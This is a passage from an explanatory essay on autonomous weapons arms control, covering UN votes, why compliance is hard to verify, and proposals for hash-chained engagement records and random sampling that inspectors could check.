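Vote counts are a poor guide to what will happen. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three, including Russia, voted against it. In 2025, the United States joined Russia in opposing the next resolution. States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with mines and cluster munitions, but the largest military powers would probably stay out.

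### Could anyone check compliance?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it will hold fire when its operator does not respond. Even if they find every munition in a brigade set to wait for approval, the crews can change the setting in moments after the inspectors leave. Governments would also be reluctant to show inspectors the software, since it reveals what the weapon recognises and therefore how to deceive it.

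The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Senate's framework would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

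Some features of a weapon are easier to check because they are physical. A munition with no antenna cannot receive a stop command by radio. Inspectors can also examine whether a weapon has a separate safety controller, how many warheads it carries and how far it can travel on its battery. Governments could base more rules on such features. Inspectors could verify a rule that a certain munition must carry a command receiver, but not a rule that its operators must be attentive. However, finding a receiver doesn't prove that the software obeys the commands it receives.

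Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another approach in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), a working paper for Sharkey's committee. Inspectors would check records of individual attacks instead of trying to establish what a weapon could do. For each engagement, the armed forces using the weapon would store what the operator saw and ordered, in a form that nobody could alter without detection.

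A hash makes this possible without giving away secrets. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single pixel or digit in the file produces a completely different code. The control station would calculate the hash of each record soon after the attack and send only the hash to an international body, which could not reconstruct the picture from it. If someone later alleged an unlawful autonomous attack, the state would show the record to inspectors, who would calculate its hash again and compare it with the one sent earlier. If each record also contained the hash of the one before, inspectors could detect a missing record.

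The international body could also check a random sample of engagement records. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 engagements in a year, and in 100 of them the weapon attacks without the required approval. Inspectors who open 50 records have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the 100. With 300 records, the chance is about 95 percent.

This calculation assumes that the records exist and are accurate. A loitering munition destroys itself, so it has to transmit any record before impact. It can't do that if it has lost its communications link, which is also when autonomy is tempting. If the rules accept that 2 percent of records go missing in combat, an army could hide all 100 violations among the 200 records it is allowed to lose. A script could also press "approve" for an absent operator, and the hash would preserve the false approval. Inspectors might detect this from the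 timing, since a person is unlikely to approve 40 attacks at intervals of exactly one second.

Records could still have helped when outsiders have only wreckage. A log of the operator's commands might have settled the dispute over Kargu-2 in Libya. But a state with something to hide can refuse to show its log, and an armed group that obtained its drones on the black market will not have deposited any hashes.

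Some arms treaties have no inspectors. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is one, and states have largely observed it, perhaps because few armies wanted the weapon very much. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is another, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale. Autonomous weapons are closer to biological weapons in that armies want them and can hide a violation in software.

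Armed forces may be the most realistic users of these records. With logs of every countdown, veto and failed abort, a commander can find out whether operators stop wrong attacks in time, and investigators can tell a software fault from a bad order. Both the Senate's record-keeping duty and its repository of near misses would serve this purpose. Near misses are especially informative because they show when an override worked, which accident inquiries seldom do. The repository would be useful only if crews reported honestly, and they will be slower to report if the same records can be used to end their careers.
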